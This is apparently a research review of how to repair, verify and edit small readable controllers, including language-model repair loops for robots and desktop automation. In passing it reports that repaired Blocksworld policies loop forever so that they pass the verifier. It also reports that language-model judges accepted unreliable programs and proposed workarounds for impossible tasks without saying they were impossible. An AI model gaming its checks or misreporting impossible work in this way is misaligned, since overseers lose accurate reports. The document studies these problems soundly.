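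Comparing the score changes with penalty trees shows how much of the improvement comes from repairs carrying over to unlisted states. In the car-following task, 2,224 penalty trees made no measurable difference, because the inputs are continuous and the policy almost never meets exactly the same state twice. The score changes, computed from the same 2,224 faults, reduced the unsafe share to zero. This is convincing evidence that the repair carries over, although the comparison is a little unfair to penalty trees as a practical method because they had to use faults collected during the other method's rounds.

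Spreading did harm in Blocksworld, where the policy has to stack eight blocks without putting too many on the table. In the CI task, the loop found only one fault. Changing the scores to correct it brought the unsafe share to 0% but reduced goal-reaching by 14 points. A penalty tree for the same fault also brought the unsafe share to 0%, and it left goal-reaching intact. In the CA task, the spread removed unsafe behaviour that 15 penalty trees missed, but goal-reaching fell by more than 54 points. Cascioli and colleagues found that the repaired policies had started moving in cycles, as the robot did in the corridor example. A policy that moves blocks around forever never breaks the safety rule, so it adds nothing to the list of faults and passes the verifier.

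They describe Blocksworld as the only task where making the policy safer made it reach the goal less often. But goal-reaching also fell on the icy two-way line, by a smaller amount, from 17.2% to 13.8%. In Transport and several other tasks, the policy never reached the goal before or after the repair, so its success rate could not fall.

These results suggest starting with the narrowest repair when there are few faults, and letting repairs affect more states when there are many faults or when states seldom recur. After each repair, the editor must check separately whether the controller reaches its goal.

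### How often the loop ended with a proof

The main results cover 21 tasks, and in six of them the loop ended with a policy proved safe. The appendix lists all 47 tasks, nine of which ended with such a proof. In another nine, the loop produced no repaired policy, because fault analysis ran out of memory in seven and Gurobi ran out of time in the Beluga tasks with six and eight jigs. The other 29, including three for which no safe policy exists, ended without a proof, mostly because the verifier reached its 12-hour limit or ran out of memory.

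For these 29 tasks, an unsafe share of 0% comes from testing. Where feasible, the researchers checked every state the policy could reach from each test start, and otherwise they sampled 100 runs per start. Three of the six proofs in the main results, including the one for Beluga with five jigs, came from a verifier that Cascioli and colleagues cite only as an unpublished manuscript.

Outside Beluga, Gurobi needed at most a few seconds for repairs in nearly every task, and the algorithm never had to add a tree. Beluga with five jigs involved 2,574 faults and took 22 rounds and 45 hours of solver time, and the ensemble grew from 20 trees to 39. Cascioli and colleagues write that the loop never took more than an hour, excluding verification, which doesn't fit their figures for this task.

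Verification is slow but can find failures that fuzzing misses. On the icy two-way line, the loop without verification stopped while 29.3% of starting states were still unsafe. The verifier then found a failing run, the loop continued from there, and the final policy was provably safe.

The loop's standard verifier, which Jain, Cascioli and colleagues describe in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, groups similar states to avoid checking them one by one. Schubert and Höller instead store large sets of states in compact diagrams and calculate all the states' successors at once. Their method was faster and verified more policies on the existing benchmarks for tree ensembles, so it may be able to complete some of the tasks that timed out.

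## Can people understand and correct these controllers?

A solver can repair an ensemble of 20 trees that nobody could read, so the case for small, readable controllers depends on whether people can predict what a controller will do, notice when it is wrong, and change it for the better. Someone may be able to do one of these but not the others, so it helps to look at them separately.

### Editing a partner in a cooking game

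*Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested editing directly. Fifty people each played Overcooked-AI with a computer-controlled partner. Overcooked-AI is a research version of a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. They put ingredients in a pot, fetch a dish and deliver the soup, and both get the same score.

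The researchers wanted people to be able to edit the partner because trained partners often work with only one plan. In a trial with a publicly available agent, the human player tried passing ingredients across a counter. The agent stood still for about 80% of the remaining time, and the team scored 0. When the human player carried ingredients around the kitchen, as the agent did, the team scored 40. The agent's plan works with some partners, but a person with a better plan has no way to get the agent to follow it.

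The study used two kitchens:

- In *Forced Coordination*, a barrier separates the cooks, so they have to hand things over. Each soup earns 60 points.
- In *Optional Collaboration*, each cook can work alone. A soup with one ingredient earns 30 points and a soup that mixes onions and tomatoes earns 50, which rewards cooks for passing ingredients to each other.

Everyone played four rounds in each kitchen and knew that the aim was a high score in the last one. Paleja and colleagues randomly assigned ten people to each of these conditions:

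| Condition | Partner | Does the participant see the tree? | What happens between rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | Tree | Yes | The participant edits the tree |
| Retraining | Tree | Yes | The computer retrains the tree for five minutes |
| Viewing | Tree | Yes | Nothing changes |
| Hidden tree | Same tree as in viewing | No | Nothing changes |
| Network | Neural network | No | Nothing changes |

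### A controller with one or two tests

Paleja and colleagues trained their trees directly by reinforcement learning rather than distilling them from a network, so their study is evidence about editing but not about distillation.

Reinforcement learning improves a policy through many tiny adjustments, and a tiny adjustment to a yes-or-no test usually changes nothing. The method therefore starts with soft tests of the form

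y = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(w·x − b)))

where x is the list of inputs, w gives each input a weight, b is a threshold and α sets how sharply y moves from 0 to 1. To keep the tree readable, the method reduces each test to a single input and rounds y to a plain yes or no whenever the tree chooses an action. It treats the test as soft only when it calculates the next adjustment.

The inputs are 13 yes-or-no facts, such as what each cook is holding and whether a pot is ready. The actions are whole tasks, such as "get an onion". Each leaf holds a probability for every action, and the partner picks an action at random according to these probabilities. Trees with a single fixed action per leaf were easier to understand but performed worse in training.

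Large trees learned better than small ones, so the researchers trained trees with 256 leaves and then pruned them. Their pruning algorithm removes branches that no state can reach, so the pruned tree behaves exactly like the original. For example, if one test has already shown that the pot is ready, a second test for this further down the tree can have only one result, and the algorithm removes the other branch.

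After pruning, the tree for Forced Coordination had two leaves and the tree for Optional Collaboration had three, so the partner's whole policy was one or two tests and a few lists of probabilities.

Participants in the editing condition edited this tree in a graphical interface, with no time limit. They could add or remove tests, change the input that a test used, and change the actions in a leaf or their probabilities. Each path could have at most four tests, which limited the tree to 16 leaves.

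Participants had so little to start from that editing was closer to writing a new program than to finding a fault in an existing one. They also had no list of known faults, so they had to decide for themselves what a better partner would do.

### Editing helped in only one of the kitchens

In Forced Coordination, the network group did significantly better than each of the four tree groups, judged by each person's best round. The difference was statistically strongest for the editing group. Since all the groups were the same size, this implies that the editors had the lowest average rank of the five. Yet several editors outscored everyone in the network group in rounds three and four. A few people evidently made very good edits, while others may have made their partner worse.

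The editing group's average score in this kitchen fell after the first round and rose in the last. Paleja and colleagues compare this to the difficult period human teams often go through before they work well together. A simpler explanation is that the first edits broke a controller that had been working fairly well, and later edits repaired some of the damage. No group improved significantly from the first round to the last.

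Scoring people by their best round also hides bad edits. The first round comes before any editing, so someone who then makes the controller worse still keeps their first score. The last round is a fairer test, and the network group also scored significantly higher than the editing group in that round.

In Optional Collaboration, the editing group improved significantly over the four rounds and scored significantly higher in the last round than the group that had only viewed the tree. The network group scored significantly higher than the retraining, viewing and hidden-tree groups, but its lead over the editing group was not significant.

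The difference between the kitchens may come from the quality of the original trees. In simulation, the tree for Forced Coordination scored 78% as much as the network, while the tree for Optional Collaboration scored 58% as much. A weak controller leaves an editor more room for improvement, and a bad edit has less performance to take away. But this is a guess, because there are only two kitchens and they also differ in size and in the kinds of soup.

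Viewing the tree gave no measurable benefit in either kitchen. This is the study's cleanest comparison, because the viewing and hidden-tree groups had exactly the same partner, but it is a weak test with only ten people per group. At that size, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.3 standard deviations or larger. The trees were also so small that people may have worked out the partner's habits just by playing with it.

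The editors played only one round with each new tree before deciding what to change next, so they had very little information about whether an edit had worked. In simulation, scores for the unedited tree in Optional Collaboration varied by about 19 points from round to round, if the paper's plus-or-minus figure is a standard deviation. The difference between two single rounds would then vary by about 27 points through chance alone, which is more than half the value of a mixed soup. Human players probably add further variation. An editor could easily have kept a harmful change or undone a good one because of chance.

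### The trees started behind the network

It would be wrong to conclude from these scores that networks make better partners than readable programs. The network was already much better before anyone played with it, as these average scores from simulation show:

| Controller | Forced Coordination | Optional Collaboration |
|---|---|---|
| Tree | 315 | 171 |
| Network | 403 | 295 |
| Hand-written, each cook works alone | – | 306 |
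| Hand-written, cooks share ingredients | – | 408 |

The editors in Optional Collaboration therefore started about 124 points behind, and by the last round the remaining gap was too small to be statistically significant in groups of ten. This is encouraging for editing, but it doesn't show that the edited trees were as good as the network, because a comparison of groups this small can miss a substantial difference.

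The training also differed. The network learned with 96 simulated partners of varying skill, which prepared it for unfamiliar people, whereas each tree learned with only one. A fair comparison would need a tree and a network with the same training and about the same initial score. Distillation could provide such a pair where a small tree matches its oracle, as on several of the Atari games.

The hand-written strategies are a useful benchmark because they are also readable programs. In simulation, two cooks that shared ingredients under fixed rules scored 408, and none of the five groups came near this. The editors were free to write such a strategy, though it is unclear whether it would fit into 16 leaves. An editor would also have to think of it and work out which tests and probabilities would produce it.

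### Editing compared with five minutes of retraining

In the retraining condition, the computer tried to improve the tree without the participant's help. It worked as follows:

1. Use the latest round to update a model that imitates the participant's play.
2. Train the tree for five minutes with this model as its partner.
3. Test the new tree in simulation with the same model, and go back to the old tree if the new one is worse.
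4. Show the participant the resulting tree.

Both retraining and editing led to significant improvement over the four rounds in Optional Collaboration, and neither did in Forced Coordination. Paleja and colleagues report no significant difference between the two in the last round, but they found that people in Optional Collaboration rated the edited partner as more fluent to work with than the retrained one and viewed it more positively. People may like a partner more because they designed it, so these ratings don't show that the edited partner was better.

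The comparison was uneven in both directions. The editors could take as long as they liked, while the computer had five minutes, less than 1% of the about 12 hours it took to train the original tree. But the computer tested each change in simulation and discarded it if it did harm. The editors' changes were not tested this way, although they could have been. Paleja and colleagues suggest adding simulation and formal verification to the interface, which might prevent some of the early losses in Forced Coordination.

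### Who could use the editor

People who were more familiar with decision trees improved more in Optional Collaboration and scored higher in the last round. Experience with video games made no significant difference. The analysis seems to cover all five conditions, including two in which participants never saw a tree, so these results may not mean that knowing about trees made people better editors. Familiarity with trees may partly reflect something else, such as technical training or a systematic way of approaching the game.

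Users disagreed widely about the interface's usability. Their average score was 58.25, apparently out of 100, with a standard deviation of 27.61. Some scored it above 75 and others below 35. If only the ten editors rated it, the average for a larger group of similar people could be anywhere from about 38 to 78.

These participants were probably better prepared than most people. They were aged 18 to 32, all had some college education, and most studied engineering. Paleja and colleagues suggest that people who don't know decision trees might find it easier to give instructions in ordinary language.

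### A survey that collected ratings but no edits

Kohler and colleagues surveyed 19 machine-learning practitioners about the Pong program from INTERPRETER. The questionnaire showed four Pong policies, each from a different method: a set of polynomial equations, a very long list of numerical rules, nine weighted logic rules, and the Python program. For each one, participants gave ratings from 0 to 10 for four qualities:

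- how well they could tell which inputs matter to the decision
- how well they could follow the way the policy uses each input
- how far they trusted the policy, which the form explained as being able to check that it acts for the right reasons
- how easily they could correct it.

The Python program received the highest ratings, followed by the logic rules. This shows that practitioners find a short Python program more approachable than a page of polynomials. Participants were not asked to make corrections, so the survey produced no editing times or scores for edited programs. They were told that they did not need to read the policies carefully, only to understand the principle behind each one.

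The study's setup may also have favoured the Python program. Kohler and colleagues personally approached the participants and asked for their names, and the form placed the researchers' own method last, after three less familiar formats. The Python program was also much shorter than the equations and the long rule list, so the ratings may reflect length as much as the choice of Python.

The survey also did not ask participants whether anything in the program looked wrong. The program they saw still contained the test on `Enemy.y`, which Kohler and colleagues corrected elsewhere in the same paper, yet it received the highest rating for trust. Some participants may have rated it highly because they could see the flaw and therefore felt able to check the program. Others may have missed the flaw. Their answers would have shown how many practitioners could find a real shortcut in about a dozen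 lines of code.

### When seeing the formula makes mistakes harder to notice

Larger experiments have tested whether people notice mistakes made by models that make predictions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with a total of 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a formula that multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed number and adds up the results. Some people saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two or eight features, but both versions gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all the apartments.

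Most of the apartments were ordinary, but a few were strange, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction for that apartment was much too high. Participants who noticed this could give a lower estimate of their own.

People who saw the two-feature formula were clearly better at predicting its output. But in the first experiment, people who saw a formula, whether it had two features or eight, corrected the mistake on the three-bathroom apartment less than those who saw only the predictions. The second experiment, with prices closer to the American average, gave the same result. Most people would expect the opposite. The effect is modest, and a rough conversion of the test statistics puts it at 0.2 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second.

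The difference disappeared in the third experiment, in which participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the apartment. They tested this in the fourth experiment by showing some participants a message that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Without the message, corrections were again smaller among people who saw the formula than among those who did not, but with the message this difference was no longer significant.

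The warning clearly helped people make larger corrections overall, but it may not have removed the whole disadvantage of seeing the formula. For one strange apartment, the difference between the groups almost vanished. For an even stranger one, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, about half the difference seems to have remained, though this remainder could have been due to chance.

### From apartment prices to controllers

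These experiments concern predictions, not control. Each apartment was a separate case, so a mistake on one had no effect on the next. Participants could override a prediction but could not change the formula. A controller's mistakes may be easier to notice because they have visible consequences, such as a missed ball. But the decision that caused the mistake may have come many steps earlier, and participants in the apartment task never had to trace a mistake back to an earlier decision.

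The task also differs from an editor's. Participants judged one case at a time, and the formula on display distracted them from a strange one, whereas an editor can read a program to work out where it will fail. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did this themselves when they used the large number attached to bathrooms to design apartments that the formula would overprice. They note that this would have been harder with a black box.

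The results suggest that someone reviewing a controller should look at the situation before the code. The reviewer could watch a recording, write down what the controller should do at a particular moment, and then trace the state to its leaf. The volunteers who corrected the autopilot worked in roughly this order. Software could also point out states that were rare in training, as the message did with unusual apartments. No experiment on controllers here directly tests either idea, but both are easy to try.

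### Experts, larger programs and unknown faults

The participants in these studies were mostly engineering students, machine-learning practitioners or members of the public. The people who might edit a real controller, such as a building manager or a robot technician, know the task much better but may know less about decision trees. The Overcooked results suggest they would have both an advantage and a disadvantage. The soccer-robot experiments included a domain expert, with mixed results, but that expert adjusted only numbers, not rules.

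The trees that people edited in Overcooked were also small. They started with two or three leaves and could not grow beyond 16, while some distilled controllers have more than a thousand. A person can read a three-leaf tree at a glance, so success with one doesn't show that people can find a bad rule among hundreds. For that, they would probably need search tools or recordings of failures, and an experiment would have to test the person and the tools together.

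The Overcooked study also measured only the score, so it can't show whether people failed to notice a problem or noticed it but failed to fix it. Researchers could test this by planting known faults in some programs and leaving others intact. They could then measure how many faults people find, how often people change a rule that was already right, and how the edited controller performs over many runs. Giving some participants the program, some a recording of its behaviour and some both would show how much the readable code helps.

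Planted faults also have a weakness, because researchers tend to plant the kinds of fault they already know about. For small planning tasks, the fault analysis used in computed repairs can avoid this problem by listing the wrong decisions in a trained policy's failed runs, without anyone choosing them in advance. An experimenter could hide that list, ask people to find what is wrong with the program, and then compare their answers with the list.

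## Language models as editors of controller code

Paleja and colleagues suggest letting people correct a controller in ordinary language. A large language model can turn their words into code. It is a neural network that writes text or code in response to a written request, called the *prompt*. In recent experiments, language models also look for the fault and propose the change, often without human help.

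A language model wrote most of the programs in these experiments from a description of the task, rather than distilling them from a learned controller. The experiments are still evidence about editing, because the model changes readable code that picks an action for each state. But code from a language model tends to have named steps and comments, while a distilled tree consists of thresholds fitted by an algorithm. The tree may be harder for a language model to edit, so the results may not carry over fully.

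### The repair loop

These systems all repeat the same cycle: run the program, record a failure, propose a change, test the new version, and keep or reject it. *HuGo* (Choi, Ye et al., 2026) applies this cycle to a program that controls a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. The program reads the positions of the robot and nearby objects 10 or 50 times a second. It outputs ten numbers that specify how to walk and turn, where to put the hands, and how high to hold the body. A separate, fixed neural network converts these numbers into joint movements.

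The language model, GPT-5.4, gets a description of the task, the robot, the inputs and the available commands, but no example programs. It writes a first version and then improves it as follows:

1. Run the program from 100 starting positions in simulation and record how often it succeeds.
2. Take the first failed run. The language model writes a small analysis program that summarises the recorded numbers and picks out important video frames.
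3. From this summary and ten frames, the model writes an explanation of what went wrong.
4. The model proposes a local change to the code and leaves the rest alone.
5. Run the new version from the same 100 positions. If it succeeds more often, it replaces the old one, and the search for the next improvement begins. If not, the change and its results go into a memory of failed attempts, and the model tries something else.

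The model gets up to three attempts at each improvement. The loop stops when the program succeeds every time, when the model has made seven improvements, or when all three attempts at one improvement fail. Each accepted change clears the memory, which keeps the prompt short.

Step 5 runs the whole edited program but accepts a change only if that change alone raises the success rate. It would therefore reject both edits in the corridor example if they were proposed one at a time. The language model could propose both edits as a single change, but only if it inferred that both were needed.

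### What refinement added on a humanoid robot

Choi and colleagues tested five tasks with two different low-level networks. The table shows the success rate for the best of ten programs, before and after refinement, from 100 starting positions not used to refine or select them:

| Task | Network 1: before | Network 1: after | Network 2: before | Network 2: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass under low gates | 100% | 100% | – | – |
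| Pass through narrow gates | 67.2% | 96.2% | 65.9% | 97.5% |
| Press a button | 73.9% | 80.0% | 48.7% | 85.8% |
| Push a box to a target | 49.3% | 89.3% | 46.3% | 61.8% |
| Lift a box | 44.6% | 75.9% | 11.0% | 24.9% |

Refinement helped in every task that left room for improvement. For comparison, the researchers trained a high-level network by reinforcement learning, using the same inputs and commands and a hand-designed reward for each task. It never succeeded more than about 11% of the time. In the box-pushing task, it usually brought the box to the target and then immediately pushed it off again.

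Generating several programs also raised the success rate. Averaged over the tasks, the rate was 43.9% for a single refined program and 79.1% for the best of ten, at a cost of about $11 per task. Local changes seldom replace a poor overall plan, so it helps to start from several different plans.

The table doesn't show how much of the gain came from diagnosing failures, because refinement also gave each program up to 21 further attempts. Choi and colleagues partly separated these effects in another experiment, which started from programs that almost always failed and varied only what the language model saw of each failed run. Average success rose to 30.3% when the model saw only the recorded numbers, and to 52.6% when it also saw the selected video frames. Both versions had the same limit on attempts, so the information about the failure probably helped. The researchers ran each version only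 five times per task and the results varied widely, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

### A fault the model missed and one it found

The box-lifting programs often moved the hands straight to the width of the box without first leaving clearance. With the less precise of the two networks, the hands knocked the box off its stand. The language model detected that the box fell but did not link the fall to the path of the arms, so it never changed that part of the code. After the researchers added a short hint about the geometry to the prompt, the model corrected the code, and success with that network rose from 24.9% to 72.3%.

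The loop did better with a program for pressing a button, which succeeded 90% of the time in simulation but only 20% of the time on the real robot. Using recordings from the real robot, the language model found that the hand stopped a few centimetres short. It moved the target further in, and later increased this margin and made the robot press for longer. Over three accepted changes, success rose to 50%, then 60%, then 90%. Refining the program in simulation could not have revealed the fault, because it did not occur there.

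Each of these later figures comes from ten trials, so 90% means nine successes, and the true rate could be as low as about 55%. Tests this small can also lead to useless changes being accepted. Suppose a program succeeds half the time and has scored 5 out of 10. A change that makes no difference still has a 38% chance of scoring 6 or more, and if three such changes are tried, the chance that at least one does so is about 76%. The overall improvement on the robot is probably too large to be explained this way, but the step from 50% to 60% could easily be chance.

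The program also needs exact positions, which a motion-capture system supplied on the real robot. Choi and colleagues suggest using finished programs to train a network that works from camera images.

### Repairing programs that operate a computer

*Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (Suh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for repairing programs that automate recurring tasks in desktop software. This method is closer to distillation because each program starts as a recording of a neural agent attempting the task. A language model converts the recording into code, replaces screen coordinates with descriptions such as `click("File menu")`, and turns values such as dates into variables. When the program runs, other models find the buttons and check conditions on the screen, but the code determines the order of the steps.

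In one task, the program had to make the background of every slide in a presentation blue. The first version pressed Ctrl+A to select all the slides, but this had no effect, so only the first slide changed. The repaired version changed all the backgrounds with a script, reloaded the file and checked that the slide was blue.

Two language-model judges look for such failures. One inspects the final state of the computer, including saved files, and the other compares screenshots to find the first step that went wrong. After a failure, the neural agent continues the task from that point. A coding model, the *healer*, then rewrites the program using the judges' diagnosis and a summary of the agent's successful actions. The loop ends when up to five runs in a row pass, or after five rounds.

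The healer rewrites the whole program, whereas HuGo changes only part of it. The loop also doesn't compare success rates between versions, so if no version passes, it returns the last one, even if an earlier one was better.

Suh and colleagues measured how many tasks each method solved in all three of three runs. They used 361 tasks from OSWorld, a collection of everyday computer tasks, and 169 from ScienceBoard, which covers scientific software:

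| Tasks and language model | Agent plans every run | Program without repair | Program after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceBoard, GPT-5.6 Terra | 13.6% | 11.8% | 26.0% |
| ScienceBoard, Claude Opus 5 | 29.6% | 9.5% | 42.6% |
| OSWorld, GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.6% | 47.1% | 50.4% |
| OSWorld, Claude Opus 5 | 68.4% | 45.2% | 72.0% |

Repair helped in all four cases, even though the unrepaired programs started from three recordings instead of one. The repaired programs were 15 to 217 times cheaper to run than the agent, so they recovered the cost of building them after 3 to 27 runs. On OSWorld, the agent solved slightly more tasks in an average run, but the code was more consistent.

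The programs did worse on workflows that take a skilled person more than an hour on average. They solved 16.8% of these tasks in all three runs, compared with 22.4% for the agent. They averaged 970 lines, which would make them hard for a person to review.

### Training on variants of a task

A program repaired on one version of a task may contain values that work only for that version. Suh and colleagues therefore also ran the repair loop on variants of the task. Some variants changed a value in the request, such as a date or file name, and others changed the starting situation, for example by closing the document or opening a dialog that blocks the window. The variants serve the same purpose as the LazyEnemy version of Pong.

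The researchers then tested the finished programs on the original tasks, which they had not used in the repair loop. The programs solved 55% of 40 tasks after training on changed values and 60% of 35 tasks after training on changed starting situations, again counting only tasks solved in all three runs. AutoRPA, an earlier method that trained on the same variants, solved 37.5% and 51.4%. The second gap is only three tasks. Neither comparison shows how much the variants themselves contributed, because both methods used them.

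### A check before each action

Variants can prepare a program only for anticipated changes, so Suh and colleagues added a check for unanticipated ones. Before every action that changes something, such as a click or a file edit, a model that can read images receives the action, the comment that explains it, and the current screen. The model answers whether the action should run now, and the system blocks it if the model gives "no" a probability of at least 0.78.

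After a block, the system can hand the task to the neural agent, start another repair or ask a person. The researchers suggest human review for sensitive fields such as healthcare and finance.

Of the two models tested for this check, one wrongly interrupted at most 8.4% of correct runs but let through 17 of the 24 actions it should have blocked. The other let through only 6 of the 24 but interrupted 9.4% to 25% of correct runs, depending on the tasks. The estimates of missed errors are rough because they rest on only 24 cases. Still, a person relying on the first model would miss most of the errors, and switching to the second would mean handling many false alarms.

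### Feedback or just more attempts?

A repair loop may succeed even if its diagnosis is useless, because every round gives the language model another try. Aphale and Singh tested this in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026), using a simulated robot arm that lifts and stacks cubes. Their main experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small language model with 7 billion learned parameters. They collected 252 failed programs and gave the model up to five retries for each, always starting from the original scene.

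The simplest method was *resampling*, in which the model writes a new program without any information about the failure. The model's first attempts succeeded 18.9% of the time, and at least one of five attempts succeeded in 68.3% of cases. Five independent attempts at the first-attempt rate would produce at least one success in about 65% of cases (1 − 0.811⁵).

For the method with feedback, a rule-based program sorted each failure into one of 14 kinds and looked up short instructions for it, such as an instruction to lift the object after grasping it. The researchers call this *compiled* feedback. They compared it with instructions that did not match the failure:

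| Information for each retry | Failures recovered |
|---|---|
| None (resampling) | 68.3% |
| Instructions for the actual failure | 85.3% |
| Instructions for a different kind of failure in the same task | 86.1% |
| One fixed set of instructions for each task | 86.1% |

The instructions clearly helped, but matching them to the failure made no detectable difference, although the results don't rule out a true difference of about five percentage points either way. On 700 new scenes, giving the fixed instructions before the first attempt raised initial success from 19.3% to 36.9%, though the rest of the prompt also changed. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from general advice about the task, which someone could write before seeing any failures.

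Bad feedback can lead to lower recovery than resampling. In a task that required the robot to hold a nut by its rim, the model received feedback to grasp objects at the centre. Recovery was 82.5%, compared with 97.5% with resampling.

These results may not hold for stronger models. Most of the experiments used models with 3 or 7 billion parameters, and the feedback gave only the broad type of failure. Aphale and Singh also tried a model with 32 billion parameters, but it recovered 52 of 55 failures with or without feedback, so any benefit from feedback would have been hard to detect. HuGo used a much stronger model and gave it far more detail about each failure. But the main results for HuGo and the computer-use system don't include a comparison with fresh programs written on the same budget, which would show how much the diagnosis adds.

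### Why editing the old program did worse

In every condition in the table above, the model wrote a new program without seeing the failed one. Aphale and Singh also showed the model its failed program and the compiled feedback, and asked for a revision. This recovered 21.4% of the 252 failures, far fewer than resampling. In an earlier version of the experiment, the model received the old program, a written critique and a record of the run, and recovered 25.0%.

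If every retry were equally likely to succeed, a 21.4% success rate over five retries would mean about 5% per retry, compared with about 20% for resampling. The revised programs were closer to the failed ones than new programs were, so the model may have kept the faulty part. But the editing conditions also used a different instruction, and the researchers could not tell which change caused the drop.

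Small models can edit well under other conditions. In *Efficient Skill Grounding via Code Refactoring with Small Language Models*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) also used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model. It adapted programs for other robots after a larger model had written them and tested them on one robot. A structured list of each program's requirements and each robot's capabilities showed which parts to change. The small model's success rate was within 7 percentage points of the rate for a system that used the much larger GPT-5.2-Codex.

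The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but one plausible explanation is that the small model could make a local change when the rest of the program worked and it didn't have to locate the problem itself. For a distilled tree, an editor could trace a failure to its leaf, or use the fault analysis from computed repairs, and then ask a language model to change only the faulty part.

### What the human expert still has to do

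Someone still has to define success. HuGo keeps any change that raises the success rate, so it would keep one that made the robot press the button more often but brush against a wall on the way, unless the test ruled out such contact. This is another case of a weak specification, but an automatic loop can try many changes before anyone notices the flaw.

Language models cannot yet dependably replace a good test. When Suh and colleagues compared their language-model judges with the official tests, the judges rejected 69.3% to 94.4% of unreliable programs but accepted only 11.4% to 40.1% of reliable ones. In one of the four settings, fewer than half of the programs the judges accepted were reliable.

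A human annotator also examined 16 failures to see whether the screenshot judge had found the right step. The judge was right or nearly right in nine of the ten cases where the failure was visible on the screen, but in none of the six where it happened inside a script. Two tasks in the sample were impossible, such as choosing a program theme that did not exist. The judges suggested ways to complete them instead of reporting that they were impossible.

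An expert can also supply a missing diagnosis, as with the box, or write advice for the task before the first attempt. Local changes are easier to review than a complete rewrite, because the reviewer can concentrate on a few altered lines instead of checking the whole program again. Both repair loops run without a person approving each change, so the results don't show how many bad changes a reviewer would catch.

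For small tree programs, an editor could also add a formal check to the acceptance step. The language model could then propose any change, but the loop would keep only versions that satisfy the specification.

### Using language models to measure readability

Reviewing changes requires readable code, and experiments with human readers are expensive. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, proposed an automatic score called LINT. It works as follows:

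1. A language model explains the program in ordinary language, without going through it line by line.
2. Another model checks the explanation for programming terms and asks for a new one if it finds any.
3. A third model tries to write the program again from the explanation alone. It gets five attempts, and the best one counts.
4. The score is the similarity between the behaviour of the original and the new program, such as the share of states in which they choose the same action.

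The researchers tested the score with GPT-4 on 20 programs for MicroRTS, a strategy game. They made the programs harder to read by adding lines that had no effect on play. The reconstructed programs chose the same action as the originals in 94.5% of states with no added lines, 86.6% with 10, and 73.2% with 23. A different program picked at random from the same set agreed with the original in 73.3% of states, so by this measure the explanation was no more helpful than a random pick once 23 lines were added.

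Distilled trees can be hard to read because of useless lines, but also because of quantities such as the difference between a submarine's height and the player's horizontal position. Bashir and colleagues say that user studies should remain the gold standard, partly because a language model may know more about the game than the intended reader. They also warn against training programs to maximise the score.

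A program can also be easy to explain but wrong. The Pong program with the test on `Enemy.y` would probably score well, because an explanation could mention the opponent's vertical position. The score measures whether the explanation preserves the program's behaviour, not whether a reader would notice the flaw.

In *ORCAID*, Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to rate rules distilled from neural networks. A single test in these rules can combine several inputs. On seven of nine control tasks, the models rated the rules as easier to interpret than ordinary decision trees. *ORCAID* leaves a comparison with human ratings for future work, as does *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which uses a language model to explain scheduling programs. The scheduling paper suggests checking that each explanation mentions only concepts in the program and correctly states the direction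 of each input's effect.

*On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies* (2026), a study of ordinary code, reports that language models agree best with professional developers about how understandable code is, and less well with students, including PhD students. Asking a model to take the perspective of a particular kind of reader did not reliably improve agreement. A good score from a model may therefore be weak evidence that a building manager or robot technician could follow the program.

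*Back to the Future* (2026) tests an automatic readability measure against 1,100 pieces of code that people had rated. With a similar collection of controllers, researchers could test LINT properly, but ratings alone would not be enough. In the study of developers and students, bachelor's students believed they understood a piece of code in 19.3% of cases when they could answer at most one question about it correctly. A test for controllers should therefore also ask people to predict what the program will do.

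## Retraining or editing the network instead

Most of the repairs so far changed a program or a tree and left the neural network alone. A team that still has the network can correct it instead, by training it further or by directly changing its *weights*, the learned numbers that determine its output. This avoids the loss of performance that distillation can cause, but makes it harder to tell what else the correction affects.

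### Hiding the opponent and training again

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, discovered the Pong shortcut with SCoBots, a system that splits a game controller into three steps:

1. Software lists the objects on the screen, with properties such as position and colour.
2. Fixed functions calculate relations between the objects, such as distance and speed.
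3. A small network learns to choose actions from these numbers, and VIPER then distils it into a decision tree.

In Pong, the tree relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The researchers tested this with NoEnemy, a version of the game in which the opponent plays but is invisible. Both the SCoBots agent and ordinary networks that worked from screen images fell to the level of random play. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influence a network, had not revealed the problem because they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected for a sound player.

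To fix this shortcut, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and, it appears, trained a new agent, which could play both ordinary Pong and NoEnemy. Kohler and colleagues later fixed the same shortcut in a distilled program by swapping one variable.

Removing the opponent's position from the inputs guarantees that the agent can't react to it in any state, but also rules out sensible uses of it, such as aiming away from the opponent. The new agent could still win by returning steep shots that are hard to reach. The variable swap is more precise, since it changes one test and leaves the opponent's position available to the rest of the program.

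Retraining also takes longer. Training each agent took 20 million frames and an average of 7.5 hours across the games, while INTERPRETER can distil an existing network in minutes. The person making the correction still has to know which inputs describe the opponent. SCoBots got its list of objects from the game's memory. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) describes a later version with components that learn to detect objects without labelled examples.

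### Changing the reward

Kohler and colleagues' Kangaroo program fights monkeys instead of climbing up to the young kangaroo, and they described no edit to the program. Delfosse and colleagues addressed the same fault by retraining with an added reward based on the mother kangaroo's distance from her young, and the new agent completed the level.

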